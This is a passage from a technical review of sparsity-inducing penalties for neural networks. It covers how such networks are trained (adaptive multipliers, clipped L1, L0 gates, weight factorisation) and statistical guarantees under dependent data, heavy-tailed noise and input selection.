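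Under this rule, λ can stay large long after the network has reached its target. Suppose ε is 30%, η is 0.01 and the density stays at 100% for 100 steps. Then λ rises to 0.7. If the density later settles at 29%, each step lowers λ by only 0.0001, so λ takes 7,000 steps to return to zero. In the meantime the penalty keeps removing gates that the constraint allows. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore reset λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. The density can then drift slightly above the target, which makes λ grow again.

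In their experiments, a fixed penalty made density hard to control. For ResNet18, an image classifier, density stayed above 80% while λ rose by several orders of magnitude, then fell suddenly below 40%. The adaptive multiplier came close to every target. For the larger ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, targets of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% gave densities of 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3%. With a separate constraint on each of 48 layers, overall density deviated from its target by at most 1.4 percentage points. Each gate in these tests controlled a group of weights, but the paper also reports the same control with one gate per weight on MNIST and TinyImageNet.

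An adaptive λ can reach sizes that no fixed λ produces, such as two non-zero weights in the example of the line. This is possible because training can settle at a network that is not a global minimum for the current λ, or because λ can keep changing indefinitely. Gallego-Posada and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may have no stable solution and that the density could oscillate indefinitely, but in their experiments the oscillations died out quickly.

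*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning. One of its tests requires a linear classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. It tries the same 20 values as fixed penalty strengths and as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier. The multiplier reached the target with 15 of them. Only one fixed penalty avoided a useless solution, and it overshot to 75%. The adaptive method still requires choosing a step size, but that choice mattered much less in this test. The test is small and does not involve sparsity, although *Position* reports that overshooting also hurt performance in a sparsity experiment.

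A more recent variant adds a second adaptive term. *ConSA* (2026) uses it to control sparsity in the attention mechanism of language models, rather than in individual weights. With r for the current sparsity and ρ for the target, the penalty is

λ(r − ρ) + c(r − ρ)².

Gradient ascent updates both λ and c during training. The derivative with respect to c is a square, so c never decreases, and a persistent deviation is penalised more and more heavily. The target is an equality, so λ can become negative and push a network that is too sparse back towards the target.

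All these methods leave the user to decide how the target should change with n. For d = 4 and α = 2, the best S is of order √n log n, so the number of non-zero weights should grow about four times as large when n rises from 10,000 to 100,000. For α = 4, it should grow only 2.7 times as large. A fixed density in a fixed network keeps this number constant, which makes sense when memory or computing time is the limit. To get the lowest error, the user has to choose the density on held-out data, as with λ.

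## Can a network be trained under such a penalty?

The guarantees so far apply to the exact minimiser of the penalised objective, and nobody knows how to compute that minimiser for a deep network. In practice, users start from random weights and lower the objective step by step. Ohn and Kim developed an algorithm that does this under the clipped L1 penalty and sets some weights exactly to zero during training, so the network needs no pruning afterwards.

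### The algorithm for clipped L1

The clipped L1 norm is one convex function minus another. For a single weight,

min(|θ|/τ, 1) = |θ|/τ − max(|θ| − τ, 0)/τ.

The first term is the ordinary L1 norm divided by τ. The second cancels its growth beyond τ and, with its minus sign, is concave. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so replacing this part with its tangent at the current weights gives an upper bound on the penalty. Let hⱼ be the sign of weight j (1 or −1) if its current size exceeds τ, and 0 otherwise. The upper bound on the whole objective, called the surrogate, is then

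empirical risk + (λ/τ) Σ (|θⱼ| − hⱼθⱼ) + λ × (number of weights currently above τ).

Only an L1 penalty and a linear term remain, and a standard method called proximal gradient descent can handle both. With learning rate η, one update has three steps:

1. Compute gⱼ, the derivative of the empirical risk with respect to weight j.
2. Set uⱼ = θⱼ − η(gⱼ − (λ/τ)hⱼ).
3. Move uⱼ towards zero by ηλ/τ, and make it exactly zero if it is closer to zero than that.

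The last step is the soft thresholding that solves the one-weight L1 problem. Ordinary gradient descent on an L1 penalty lacks this step, and *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the weights tend to jump back and forth across zero without settling there.

The algorithm then recomputes h and repeats. If an update has raised the surrogate, the algorithm keeps the old h and continues until the surrogate is no higher than when it last set h, or until it reaches a maximum number of steps.

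The surrogate equals the true objective at the current weights and is never below it elsewhere, so any change that lowers the surrogate lowers the true objective at least as much. Ohn and Kim prove nothing further about the algorithm. The weights may not converge, and they may not end near a global minimum, because the surrogate still contains the empirical risk, which is non-convex in the weights. The guarantee also requires the surrogate to fall on the full training set. A step can raise the surrogate if the gradient comes from a small random batch of examples, as is usual with large data sets. Ohn and Kim plot the objective for one simulated data set as evidence that it falls steadily in practice.

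### One weight, step by step

For a weight above τ, the surrogate penalty is constant at λ from zero upwards and equals λ + 2λ|θ|/τ below zero. The weight therefore takes the plain gradient step, θ − ηg, as long as the result is positive. If the step would carry it past zero by less than 2ηλ/τ, it becomes exactly zero. If the step would carry it further, it changes sign and ends up 2ηλ/τ closer to zero than the plain step would have put it. The same holds for negative weights, with the signs reversed.

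A weight of size τ or less has h = 0, so the update shrinks θ − ηg towards zero by the full ηλ/τ. A zero weight therefore stays at zero unless its gradient is larger than λ/τ in absolute value.

The table uses λ = τ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, which makes λ/τ equal to 1 and ηλ/τ equal to 0.1.

| Current weight | Gradient | Plain gradient step | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | −0.15 | 0 |
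| 0.05 | 3 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.008 | −0.5 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the last row the weight returns at 0.05, which is above τ, so the next update does not shrink it.

None of these rules involves comparing the benefit of a weight with its penalty. In the one-weight problem with loss (θ − z)²/2, a non-zero weight can reduce the loss by up to z²/2 and incurs a penalty of λ = 0.01. If z = 0.1, the benefit is at most 0.005, so the best solution is zero, but a weight that starts at 0.05 moves to 0.1 and stays there. A weight that starts at zero stays at zero even if z = 0.8, where the gradient has size 0.8 and the possible benefit is 0.32. Which weights end up non-zero therefore depends heavily on where they start and which of them cross zero during training.

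### What happens at the τ the theorems require

For the network with five hidden layers of 100 nodes, the theorems required a τ of about 10⁻¹⁶ at n = 1,000. With λ = 0.01, λ/τ is then about 10¹⁴, which is larger than any realistic gradient, so a weight that reaches zero stays there. With η = 0.1, a weight that crosses zero becomes zero unless it overshoots by more than 2 × 10¹³. Training is then ordinary gradient descent, except that it permanently deletes a weight the first time a step carries it across zero.

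At this τ, the value of λ has no effect on this rule, although the oracle inequality depends on λ. Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces λ/τ to 10¹², which is still too large to reach, so every weight follows the same path. The final number of non-zero weights depends on the initial weights, the learning rate, the noise in the gradients and the length of training.

Rounding error is also a problem. Single-precision numbers, which are common in training, hold about seven significant digits, so adding ηλ/τ = 10¹³ to 0.3 gives 10¹³, and subtracting it again leaves zero. A program that carries out the three steps as written therefore sets every ordinary weight to zero at the first update. Programming the rules for crossing zero directly avoids this.

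For λ to influence training, λ/τ must be comparable to the gradients. If λ is 0.01 and the gradients are around 1, τ must be around 0.01, which is 10¹⁴ times the theorems' limit. Kurisu and colleagues used a τ of 10⁻⁹ in their simulations, which is also far too small for this update. With λ = 0.01, a zero weight would need a gradient above 10 million to move away from zero. A user could train with a large τ and lower it towards the end. The theorems allow this but don't guarantee that the final objective will be close to its minimum.

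### Random gates

The other main approach keeps the L0 norm and makes the network random. It comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, and Gallego-Posada and colleagues built their density constraint on it. Each weight becomes a product θⱼ = wⱼzⱼ, where wⱼ is an ordinary number and zⱼ is a gate that is 1 with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise. The expected L0 norm is the sum of the πⱼ, which is smooth, and training minimises

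expected empirical risk + λ Σ πⱼ.

Random gates leave the minimum of the L0-penalised objective unchanged and need no clipping threshold. For any gate probabilities, the objective is an average of L0-penalised objectives over the possible gate settings, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. It equals the lowest when each gate is always on or always off, as in the best setting.

The difficulty is the effect of πⱼ on the empirical risk. A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative. Louizos and colleagues reject two existing remedies, one because its gradient estimates are very noisy and the other because they are biased. They instead let the gate take values between 0 and 1 as well, using what they call the hard concrete distribution. Each gate has one trainable number a, and a draw works as follows:

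1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + a)/t), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and t = 2/3.
3. Stretch the result to 1.2s − 0.1, which can fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Set z to 0 if the stretched value is negative, to 1 if it is above 1, and to the value itself otherwise.

With a = 0, draws of u = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 give z = 0, 0.16 and 1. Over many draws the gate is exactly 0 about 17% of the time, exactly 1 another 17%, and in between for the rest. The probability that it is not zero is

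sigmoid(a + t log 11) ≈ sigmoid(a + 1.6),

and λ times the sum of these probabilities is the penalty.

Gradients can now pass through the gate, because the random number u does not depend on a, and once u is drawn we can differentiate z with respect to a. That derivative is zero when z is 0 or 1, so the loss affects a only in draws where the gate is partly open. The penalty pushes a down at every step. The argument about the minimum still holds, because a partly open gate only rescales its weight, and a gate with a very large positive or negative a is almost always fully on or off.

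After training, Louizos and colleagues replace the random gate with the fixed value 1.2 sigmoid(a) − 0.1, again cut off at 0 and 1. This value is zero when a is below about −2.4. At that threshold the gate is still open in 31% of training draws, so the final network can differ noticeably from the random networks used in training, whose average loss was reduced. A closed gate can reopen during training, because even at a = −5 it is open in about 3% of draws, and in those draws the loss can raise a. A weight deleted under clipped L1 with a tiny τ cannot return in this way.

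The main drawback is noisy gradients. Louizos and colleagues drew the gates once per batch of examples, which they acknowledged can increase the variance of the gradients. Their experiments used one gate per node or image feature rather than one per weight. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) cites reports that the variance is a problem in large networks and that the method's settings are hard to tune. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) draws random gates only on the first training pass and computes them deterministically after that. This removes the noise, but if the deterministic gates follow the formula above, a closed gate receives no gradient from the loss and cannot reopen. *Federated Learning With L0 Constraint Via Probabilistic Gates For Sparsity* (2025) keeps the random gates and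 replaces the fixed λ with a target density, as Gallego-Posada and colleagues did.

### Products of weights and smooth approximations

Kolb and colleagues obtain sparsity from a squared penalty, which is smooth. They write each weight as a product of k factors, w = ω₁ω₂…ω_k, and add (λ/k)(ω₁² + … + ω_k²) to the loss. The average of several positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so

(ω₁² + … + ω_k²)/k ≥ |w|^(2/k),

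with equality when all the factors have the same size. Training can balance the factors without changing w, so the penalty on w is in effect λ|w|^(2/k). Kolb and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same local and global minima. Two factors give the L1 norm. With four factors the penalty is λ√|w|, so a weight of 0.0001 costs a hundredth as much as a weight of 1, compared with a ten-thousandth under L1. This is closer to L0, but the penalty never levels off, so it still shrinks large weights and does not meet the conditions of Kurisu and colleagues.

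Factorised networks need carefully chosen initial values and a large learning rate. The derivative with respect to one factor contains the product of all the others, so a weight whose factors all start at zero never changes. Standard random initial values also fail, because the product of several small numbers is much smaller than any of them. Kolb and colleagues corrected the variance of the products, but most products still began too close to zero and a few were very large, so the team also excluded both extremes from the initial values. In one test with four factors, a small learning rate produced a network that was not sparse but generalised as well as a 99.4% sparse one trained at a large rate. Using more than four factors did not increase sparsity further.

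When a weight is the product of three or more factors, it stays at zero once it gets there, however large its gradient is. Near zero, the penalty scales with the square of the factors, while the effect on the loss scales with the product of three or more factors, which is smaller. In terms of the weight w and the number of factors k, the penalty |w|^(2/k) has an infinite slope at zero.

Smooth approximations of the L0 norm have a similar limitation. Any continuous penalty that rises from 0 to λ over a distance τ must have a slope of at least λ/τ somewhere. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) applies such an approximation to differences between images rather than to weights, but the same bound holds. The approximation's steepest slope is 0.787 divided by a width parameter, and the paper warns that training becomes unstable as the width approaches zero. *Making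 Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) penalises each parameter x by sigmoid(5|x|) and cautions that a multiplier much larger than 5 may make the gradients unstable. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this penalty is only 0.24 at |x| = 0.1, so it is smooth enough to train with but close to L1 for small parameters.

Methods for the sparsity constraint need neither λ nor τ. *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers* (2026) trains towards a prescribed number of non-zero weights with an iterative scheme that approximately preserves sparsity from step to step. Gao and colleagues keep only the largest entries of each matrix after every step, but they still compute gradients for the entries they have set to zero, so a deleted weight can return if its next update makes it one of the largest in its matrix. They lower the number of non-zero weights gradually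 over the first half of training and raise the learning rate as the network gets sparser. They also try to leave every node at least four non-zero weights, so that fewer nodes stop responding. They found these settings by experiment, and no theorem establishes how close the result comes to the constrained minimum.

### Local minima in shallow networks

For networks with one hidden layer, Pieper and Petrosyan (2020), in *Nonconvex Penalization for Sparse Neural Networks*, proved that local minima can be good enough. Their network is

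f(x) = Σ cₘ ρ(aₘ·x + bₘ),

where the weights into each node, including its bias, have a total squared size of 1. This rules out rescaling. The penalty is λ Σ φ(|cₘ|), and the number of nodes is free to change during training. A local minimum here is a network that no small change to the outer weights cₘ can improve, and that no new node with a small outer weight can improve either. The function φ starts at zero with slope 1, bends downwards smoothly and grows without limit, though possibly very slowly. One example is log(1 + γc)/γ, where a larger γ makes the penalty more concave.

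Every local minimum under such a penalty has a finite number of nodes, even with an infinite amount of data. With n observations it has at most n nodes. It also fits the data reasonably well: at the training inputs,

mean squared distance from f₀ ≤ 2λC + mean squared noise,

where C depends only on f₀.

Under L1, some global minimum also has at most n nodes, but training tends to end with clusters of nearly identical nodes. Splitting a node with outer weight 1 into two neighbours with weight 0.5 each leaves the L1 penalty unchanged and may improve the fit slightly. The same split raises the log(1 + c) penalty from 0.69 to 0.81. In an experiment with 1,000 values of a function of one variable, training ended with 130 nodes under a penalty close to L1 and 18 under the most concave penalty, and the error fell from 0.0045 to 0.0035. For a function of two variables, the number of nodes fell from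 75 to 18, but the error more than tripled, from 0.00019 to 0.00064.

These results do not fill the gap in the theory of deep networks. The bound on the fit includes the noise and does not shrink as n grows, so it gives no rate. Clipped L1 violates the conditions on φ because it is straight near zero, has a corner at τ and is constant above it. No penalty can satisfy both sets of conditions as stated, since Pieper and Petrosyan require it to grow without limit and Kurisu and colleagues require it to be constant above τ. The λ in the bound is also the penalty's slope at zero. For clipped L1 that slope is λ/τ, so a bound of the same form would be useless at τ = 10⁻¹⁶.

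Finding such a local minimum is not straightforward either, because checking whether a new node would help requires searching over all possible nodes. Pieper and Petrosyan search from a limited number of random starting points, so they may miss the best node. They describe extending the theory to deep networks as a challenging problem.

### How far are trained networks from the minimiser?

The theorem that allows for imperfect training includes a term, Ψ, which is the average amount by which the trained network's penalised objective exceeds the minimum. Ohn and Kim's descent result shows only that the objective does not rise above its starting value, where nearly every weight is non-zero and receives the full penalty.

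Their simulations with a linear target suggest that the distance can be large. The trained networks kept about 8,500 weights and were compared earlier with the zero network. A better comparison is a network that represents the target exactly with 17 non-zero weights. Ten inputs and a bias feed one node, four weights carry its value through the remaining layers, and the last two are an output weight and bias. Fitting the noise, which has variance 1, can lower the empirical risk by only about 1 compared with this network. If all 8,500 weights count fully, the larger network therefore has the lower objective only when λ is below about 0.00012, roughly 1/85 of the AIC penalty. Unless λ was that small or many of the weights were below τ, training ended well above the minimum.

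Kolb and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training a small image classifier with a plain L1 penalty and with each weight written as a product of two factors, using 100 values of λ for each. The two methods have the same minima, so their results would have matched if both had found the global minima. At 80% accuracy, however, the plain version needed twice as many weights as the factorised one, even after they pruned it, so at least one method did not find them.

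*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. It proves that iterative hard thresholding, which alternates gradient steps with setting all but the largest weights to zero, exactly recovers the weights of a sparse two-layer ReLU network under certain conditions on those weights. The result assumes that a sparse network of this kind generated the data. A general smooth f₀ is not such a network, so the result gives no minimax rate. By contrast, the guarantee in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) applies to global minimisers, not to the networks that training finds.

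With real data, a user can show that a network is far from the minimum but not that it is close. Suppose two runs with the same λ and τ end with objectives of 1.3 and 1.1. The first network's objective is then at least 0.2 above the minimum, a gap 20 times the minimax rate for d = 4, α = 2 and n = 10,000. If both runs end at 1.1, they may still have missed a much sparser network that fits equally well.

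## Do the guarantees extend to time series, heavy-tailed noise and the choice of inputs?

Ohn and Kim's theorem assumes independent observations and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It also bounds only the prediction error, so it doesn't identify which inputs matter. Later papers relax both assumptions, and a few use a penalty to select the relevant inputs.

### Dependent observations

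Neighbouring observations in a time series resemble each other, so n of them usually carry less information than n independent ones. A common model is the nonlinear autoregression

Yₜ = f₀(Yₜ₋₁, …, Yₜ₋d) + εₜ,

in which the inputs are the d previous values of the series. A series is mixing if its distant future is almost independent of its past. One measure of this is the coefficient β(k). Suppose someone who knows only the general behaviour of the series learns its whole history up to today. Then β(k) is the largest change this makes to the probability of any event k or more steps ahead, averaged over the possible histories. In an exponentially β-mixing series, β(k) is at most Ce^(-ck) for some constants C and c.

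Kurisu and colleagues use mixing to reduce the problem to the independent case. They cut the series into blocks of length a and replace every other block with an independent copy, which differs from the original with probability at most β(a). If a = (log n)/c, this probability is of order 1/n, and about n/(2a) independent blocks remain. For n = 10,000, this gives 542 blocks if c = 1 and 54 if c = 0.1. The number of blocks replaces n in part of the bound, so exponential mixing adds a factor of log n, and c affects only the constant.

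The theorem allows the size of the noise to depend on the inputs, as in models of financial volatility, but the noise must have mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails given everything that has happened so far. The distribution of the series may also change over time, although random walks seem to fall outside the theorem.

The risk in this theorem is the estimator's mean squared distance from f₀ over an independent copy of the series, for inputs in the unit cube. A user would rather know the error just after the training data end. If the inputs always have the same distribution, the expected squared error at the inputs s steps later is larger by at most 4F²β(s), where F bounds the outputs and β now refers to the inputs and responses together. This term vanishes as s grows but may be large for the next step.

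For autoregressions with standard normal noise, Kurisu and colleagues prove that the sparse-penalised estimator reaches the same rates as with independent data. If f₀ is composition-structured, the excess risk is at most the minimax rate times a little more than log⁵ n, and the user doesn't need to know the smoothness or the structure. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can improve on more than the logarithms. The class of autoregressions has to satisfy

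|f₀(x)| ≤ c₀ + c₁|x₁| + … + c_d|x_d|, with c₁ + … + c_d < 1,

which stops the series from exploding and provides one mixing bound for the whole class.

Slower mixing weakens the result. If β(k) falls only like k^(-a), the bound on the error from fitting S weights rises from about S/n to about (S/n)^(a/(a+1)). With 100 weights and 10,000 observations, it rises from about 0.01 to about 0.03 for a = 3 and 0.1 for a = 1. Kurisu and colleagues suspect that this bound is too pessimistic, at least when the inputs and the noise are independent of each other.

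### A threshold model with a jump

In a two-regime threshold model the next value depends on which side of a threshold r the current value lies:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if Yₜ₋₁ ≤ r, and Yₜ = a₂Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ otherwise.

Take a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = −0.4 and r = 0.5. Then f₀ rises to 0.4 at the threshold and drops at once to −0.2. Because of the jump, f₀ is not α-smooth for any α > 0. Even so, a small network can represent it almost exactly, because it is a sum of two ramps and two steps:

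f₀(y) = −a₁ρ(r − y) + a₁r·1(y ≤ r) + a₂ρ(y − r) + a₂r·1(y > r),

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A ReLU node computes each ramp exactly. For a step at zero, Kurisu and colleagues use

ρ(ρ(x + 1) − ρ(x) − ρ(−x)/ε),

which is 1 for x ≥ 0, 0 for x below −ε, and climbs steeply in between. This network has eight non-zero weights whatever ε is. A sharper step requires a larger weight, 1/ε, but no additional ones.

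In the earlier notation, approximation to within ε takes about ε^(-κ) weights. Here κ is zero, so the general rate n^(-2/(2+κ)) becomes 1/n. Kurisu and colleagues prove this rate up to a power of log n, which can be just above 3, provided the weight limit B grows faster than n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rate at n = 10,000 is 0.0001, compared with a minimax rate of 0.002 for a function of one input with α = 1. The user doesn't need to know in advance whether the model has thresholds, how many it has or where they are.

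Their general lower bound of 1/n doesn't cover this example, because it assumes a building block that is zero outside the unit cube, and ramps and steps don't meet this condition. But even someone who knew r could not estimate a₁ and a₂ with a squared error of smaller order than 1/n, so again only the logarithmic factors in the rate could be improved.

### Series that are not mixing

Some harmless series are not mixing. Suppose a coin is tossed at every step and scored 0 or 1, and let Yₜ be half the sum of Yₜ₋₁ and the new score. The binary digits of Yₜ are then all the tosses so far, latest first, so the value 20 steps from now still contains today's toss exactly, as its 21st digit. The future never becomes independent of the past, however long the gap, although today's toss changes that later value by less than one part in two million.

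Weak dependence is a condition that is unaffected by such traces. It requires the covariance between a function of the past and a function of the future to shrink to zero as the gap in time grows, but only for functions that change at a limited speed. In *Sparse-penalized deep neural networks estimator under weak dependence*, Kengne and Wade (2023) prove an oracle inequality for the clipped L1 penalty under this condition, assuming that the covariances fall faster than the inverse cube of the gap.

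The rates are much slower. Leaving out logarithms, their theorem allows λ = n^(-v) and gives an error of

n^(-2v/(κ+2)) + n^(-w), where w < 1/2 and v + w ≤ 1.

The best choice makes the two terms equal and gives the rate n^(-2α/(4α+d)) for α-smooth functions. With d = 4 and α = 2, this is n^(-1/3), while the minimax rate for independent data is n^(-1/2). At n = 10,000, these are 0.046 and 0.01. For very smooth targets, the rate approaches n^(-1/2), while the minimax rate approaches 1/n. The theorem could not give a rate better than about n^(-1/2) for the threshold model either.

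The method is also less adaptive, because the best v depends on α. A user who doesn't know α can set λ to about 1/√n, but the bound is then only n^(-α/(2α+d)), the square root of the minimax rate. *Penalized deep neural networks estimator with general loss functions under weak dependence* (Kengne and Wade, 2023) extends the approach to many other losses and to series whose noise level depends on the past. Its rate for very smooth targets is close to n^(-1/3).

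### One inequality for several kinds of dependence

Two years later the same two researchers took a different route in *A general framework for deep learning*. Most proofs in this area use the dependence structure only through a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average over the data can stray from its expected value. They therefore assume the inequality directly. For any function g of one observation with mean zero, variance at most v and absolute value at most A,

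P(average of g over the data ≥ t) ≤ C exp(−t²φ/(c₁v + c₂At)).

Here φ is the effective sample size introduced in the discussion of λ. Once φ is known for a type of series, replacing n with φ gives the rates.

The types differ in how they compare past and future. Strong mixing, or α-mixing, requires P(A and B) to approach P(A)P(B) for every past event A and future event B. The stricter φ-mixing requires the probability of B given A to approach P(B) even when A is very rare. The letters in these names are unrelated to smoothness or effective sample size. C-mixing compares averages of functions from a chosen class instead of probabilities of events, and includes every φ-mixing series. The table uses d = 4 and α = 2, assumes a loss that is roughly quadratic near its minimum, and omits logarithms from the last column.

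| Dependence | Effective size φ | φ at n = 10,000 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | n | 10,000 | n^(-1/2) |
| φ-mixing | n | 10,000 | n^(-1/2) |
| Strong mixing, coefficients fall like exp(−bk) | n/log² n | 118 | n^(-1/2) |
| Strong mixing, coefficients fall like exp(−b√k) | n^(1/3) | 22 | n^(-1/6) |
| C-mixing, coefficients fall like k^(-5) | n^(1/2) | 100 | n^(-1/4) |

For φ-mixing series the dependence affects only the constants c₁ and c₂, which involve the sum of the square roots of the mixing coefficients. Exponential strong mixing adds logarithmic factors, which don't change the exponent. In the last two rows the exponent gets worse. Those rates are upper bounds without matching lower bounds, so some of the loss may come from the proof.

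In some respects, the framework assumes more than the theorem of Kurisu and colleagues. It requires a stationary series (one whose distribution doesn't change over time) and a Lipschitz loss, which excludes squared loss with unbounded responses. To show that an autoregression is strongly mixing, it also assumes a limit on how fast f₀ can change, which rules out the jump in the threshold model.

### Losses for heavier tails

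A loss of limited slope has an advantage when the noise has heavy tails. The Huber loss of a residual u is

u²/2 if |u| ≤ δ, and δ|u| − δ²/2 otherwise.

With δ = 1, a residual of 10 adds 9.5 to the Huber loss, compared with 50 for the squared loss u²/2. Changing a prediction by c changes the Huber loss by at most δ|c|, however large the noise is. The proof therefore does not need the sub-Gaussian assumption and allows noise with infinite variance.

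In return, the noise has to be symmetric around zero. Suppose it is 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, so its mean is zero but it is not symmetric. With δ = 1, the prediction with the lowest expected Huber loss is f₀(x) − 0.89, and more data will not remove this error. For symmetric noise, the best predictor is f₀, and the excess risk is at most a constant times the squared distance from it. Under independent or exponentially mixing data, the penalised estimator in *A general framework for deep learning* then has the rate n^(-2α/(2α+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

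One step in the proof of that result needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. Let g be the loss of a predictor minus the loss of the best one. The proof bounds the average of g² by a multiple of the average of g. This bound fails for the absolute loss |u| when the noise is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Predicting f₀ + c, with c between −1 and 1, then has the same expected loss as predicting f₀, so g averages zero while g² averages c². The step is valid if the expected loss rises at least quadratically away from the best predictor. This holds for the logistic loss with bounded outputs, and for the Huber loss if noise values well below δ are not too rare.

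*Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle* (2026) uses a loss based on the noise distribution. If the noise has density p, the loss is −log p(Y − f(X)), and its expected value at f₀ is the entropy of the noise. Minimising this loss over the data amounts to maximum likelihood. Normal noise gives squared loss, and Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−|u|), gives absolute loss. The data may be exponentially strongly mixing.

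For noise densities proportional to exp(−|u|^r/r), with r between 1 and 2, the stated rate is n^(-rα/(rα+d)) times a little more than log⁵ n. This is minimax up to logarithms for normal noise (r = 2). For Laplace noise (r = 1) with d = 4 and α = 2, the stated rate is n^(-1/3), but the same theorem gives n^(-1/2) with a quadratic bound on the excess loss. The bound holds because a prediction that is off by c has an excess absolute loss of exactly e^(-|c|) − 1 + |c|, which is at most c²/2.

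The main obstacle to using this estimator is that p has to be known. One could estimate it from the residuals, but then the loss would depend on the fitted network, and Kengne and Wade call the theory for that version an open challenge. Their examples include values of r below 1, which give heavier tails than Laplace noise. But the theorems require the excess risk to be bounded by the distance from f₀ raised to a power of at least 1, and for these examples they establish such a bound only with the power r. The rates therefore hold for r from 1 to 2 but not for the heavier tails.

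### Which inputs matter?

If f₀ depends on only s of the d inputs and d is fixed, the clipped L1 estimator already has the rate for s inputs, n^(-2α/(2α+s)), because such a function is a composition with a single step. But low error does not imply that the network uses the right inputs. For example, a network that computes f₀(x) + 0.01x₇ has an excess risk of at most 0.0001 even if f₀ does not depend on x₇.

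Looking for the "true" non-zero weights does not help, because rescaling or reordering the hidden nodes changes the weights but not the function. In the network with five hidden layers of 100 nodes, reordering alone gives about 10⁷⁹⁰ arrangements that no amount of data can tell apart.

The set of relevant inputs, by contrast, is a property of f₀. An input is irrelevant if changing it never changes f₀, regardless of how the nodes are numbered or scaled. The data can reveal this set as long as the inputs vary separately, but if two inputs are always equal, nothing can show which of them matters.

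An input affects a network only through the first-layer weights that leave it. If all of these are zero, the network ignores the input, and reordering or rescaling the hidden nodes leaves them at zero. A network can also ignore an input whose weights are not zero, because the effects of two hidden nodes can cancel. A penalty on the first layer discourages such unnecessary connections. A selection method is called consistent if the probability that it picks exactly the relevant inputs tends to one as n grows.

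Jana (2026), in *Minimax Theory of Likelihood-Based Deep Learning for Speckle Regression*, applies a clipped L1 penalty to the first layer only. Speckle is the grainy interference in radar and ultrasound images, and it multiplies the signal:

Y = f₀(X)ξ + ε,

where ξ is standard normal and ε is normal with known variance σ². The mean of Y is zero whatever f₀ is, so squared loss is useless. The information is in the variance, f₀(X)² + σ², and the estimator minimises the average of

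Y²/(f(X)² + σ²) + log(f(X)² + σ²).

The inputs first pass through a d × N matrix Θ, and the penalty applies only to its entries. Jana proves that if f₀ is α-smooth in s unknown inputs, with α > s/2, the mean squared error at the observed inputs is of order n^(-2α/(2α+s)), up to logarithms, with high probability. The number of inputs can grow like any power of n, because it enters λ only through its logarithm. With 4,000 observations, 400 inputs, six of them relevant, and α = 6, the rate without logarithms is 0.004. For a general function of all 400 inputs, it would be 0.79. A matching lower bound shows that the rate is no slower with multiplicative noise than with additive noise alone.

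The penalty removes the need to know which inputs matter, but choosing the width N still requires knowing α, because N has to be of order (n/log n)^(s/(4α+2s)). The estimator is therefore not adaptive in the way Ohn and Kim's is.

Jana's theorem concerns estimation error, and the evidence that the method selects the right inputs comes from simulations. In 200 runs with the sample size and inputs just described, the average absolute entries of Θ were largest for the six relevant inputs, and a stronger signal made the difference clearer. These averages don't show how often the method finds the exact set, because they can favour the relevant inputs even if single runs miss one or include a wrong one. The simulations also used τ = 0.001, whereas the theorem's limit on τ for that network would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ with the theorem's constant set to 1 and B = 1.

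Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity*, do prove selection consistency, with a different penalty. They predict several outcomes from the same inputs, for instance a continuous biomarker and a yes-or-no diagnosis from gene activity, and assume that the same few inputs matter for all of them. All the outcomes share the first layer of the network, and the penalty is

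λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖,

where wⱼ contains all the first-layer weights that leave input j and ‖wⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This is a group lasso. It can set the whole of wⱼ to zero at once, which removes the input for every outcome. Like the L1 norm it never levels off, so it also shrinks the weights of relevant inputs.

Losses for outcomes on different scales are hard to add up, so Li and colleagues use only the order of the observations. For each outcome, they train the network to give the higher prediction to the observation with the higher response in each pair. They replace the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth function so that gradients exist.

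The excess risk is then a shortfall in correctly ordered pairs, so its rate can't be compared directly with that of a squared error. The rate is n^(-α/(2α+2s)) log⁴ n if the number of inputs grows slowly enough. For s = 6 and α = 6, it is n^(-1/4), up to logarithms, with fewer than about n^(1/4) inputs. With √n inputs, it slows to n^(-1/6). The penalty doesn't improve these rates. It only adds a term, λ√d, to the bound, and this term is smallest at λ = 0, so the penalty's purpose is to select inputs.

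Li and colleagues define consistency by comparing the fitted weights with the set of all weight vectors that are optimal for the smoothed objective on the full population, because the true network need not be unique. Their estimator, like Jana's, is an exact minimiser of a non-convex objective, so neither result guarantees that a network trained by gradient steps will find the right inputs.

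## Does weight sparsity explain why trained networks generalise?

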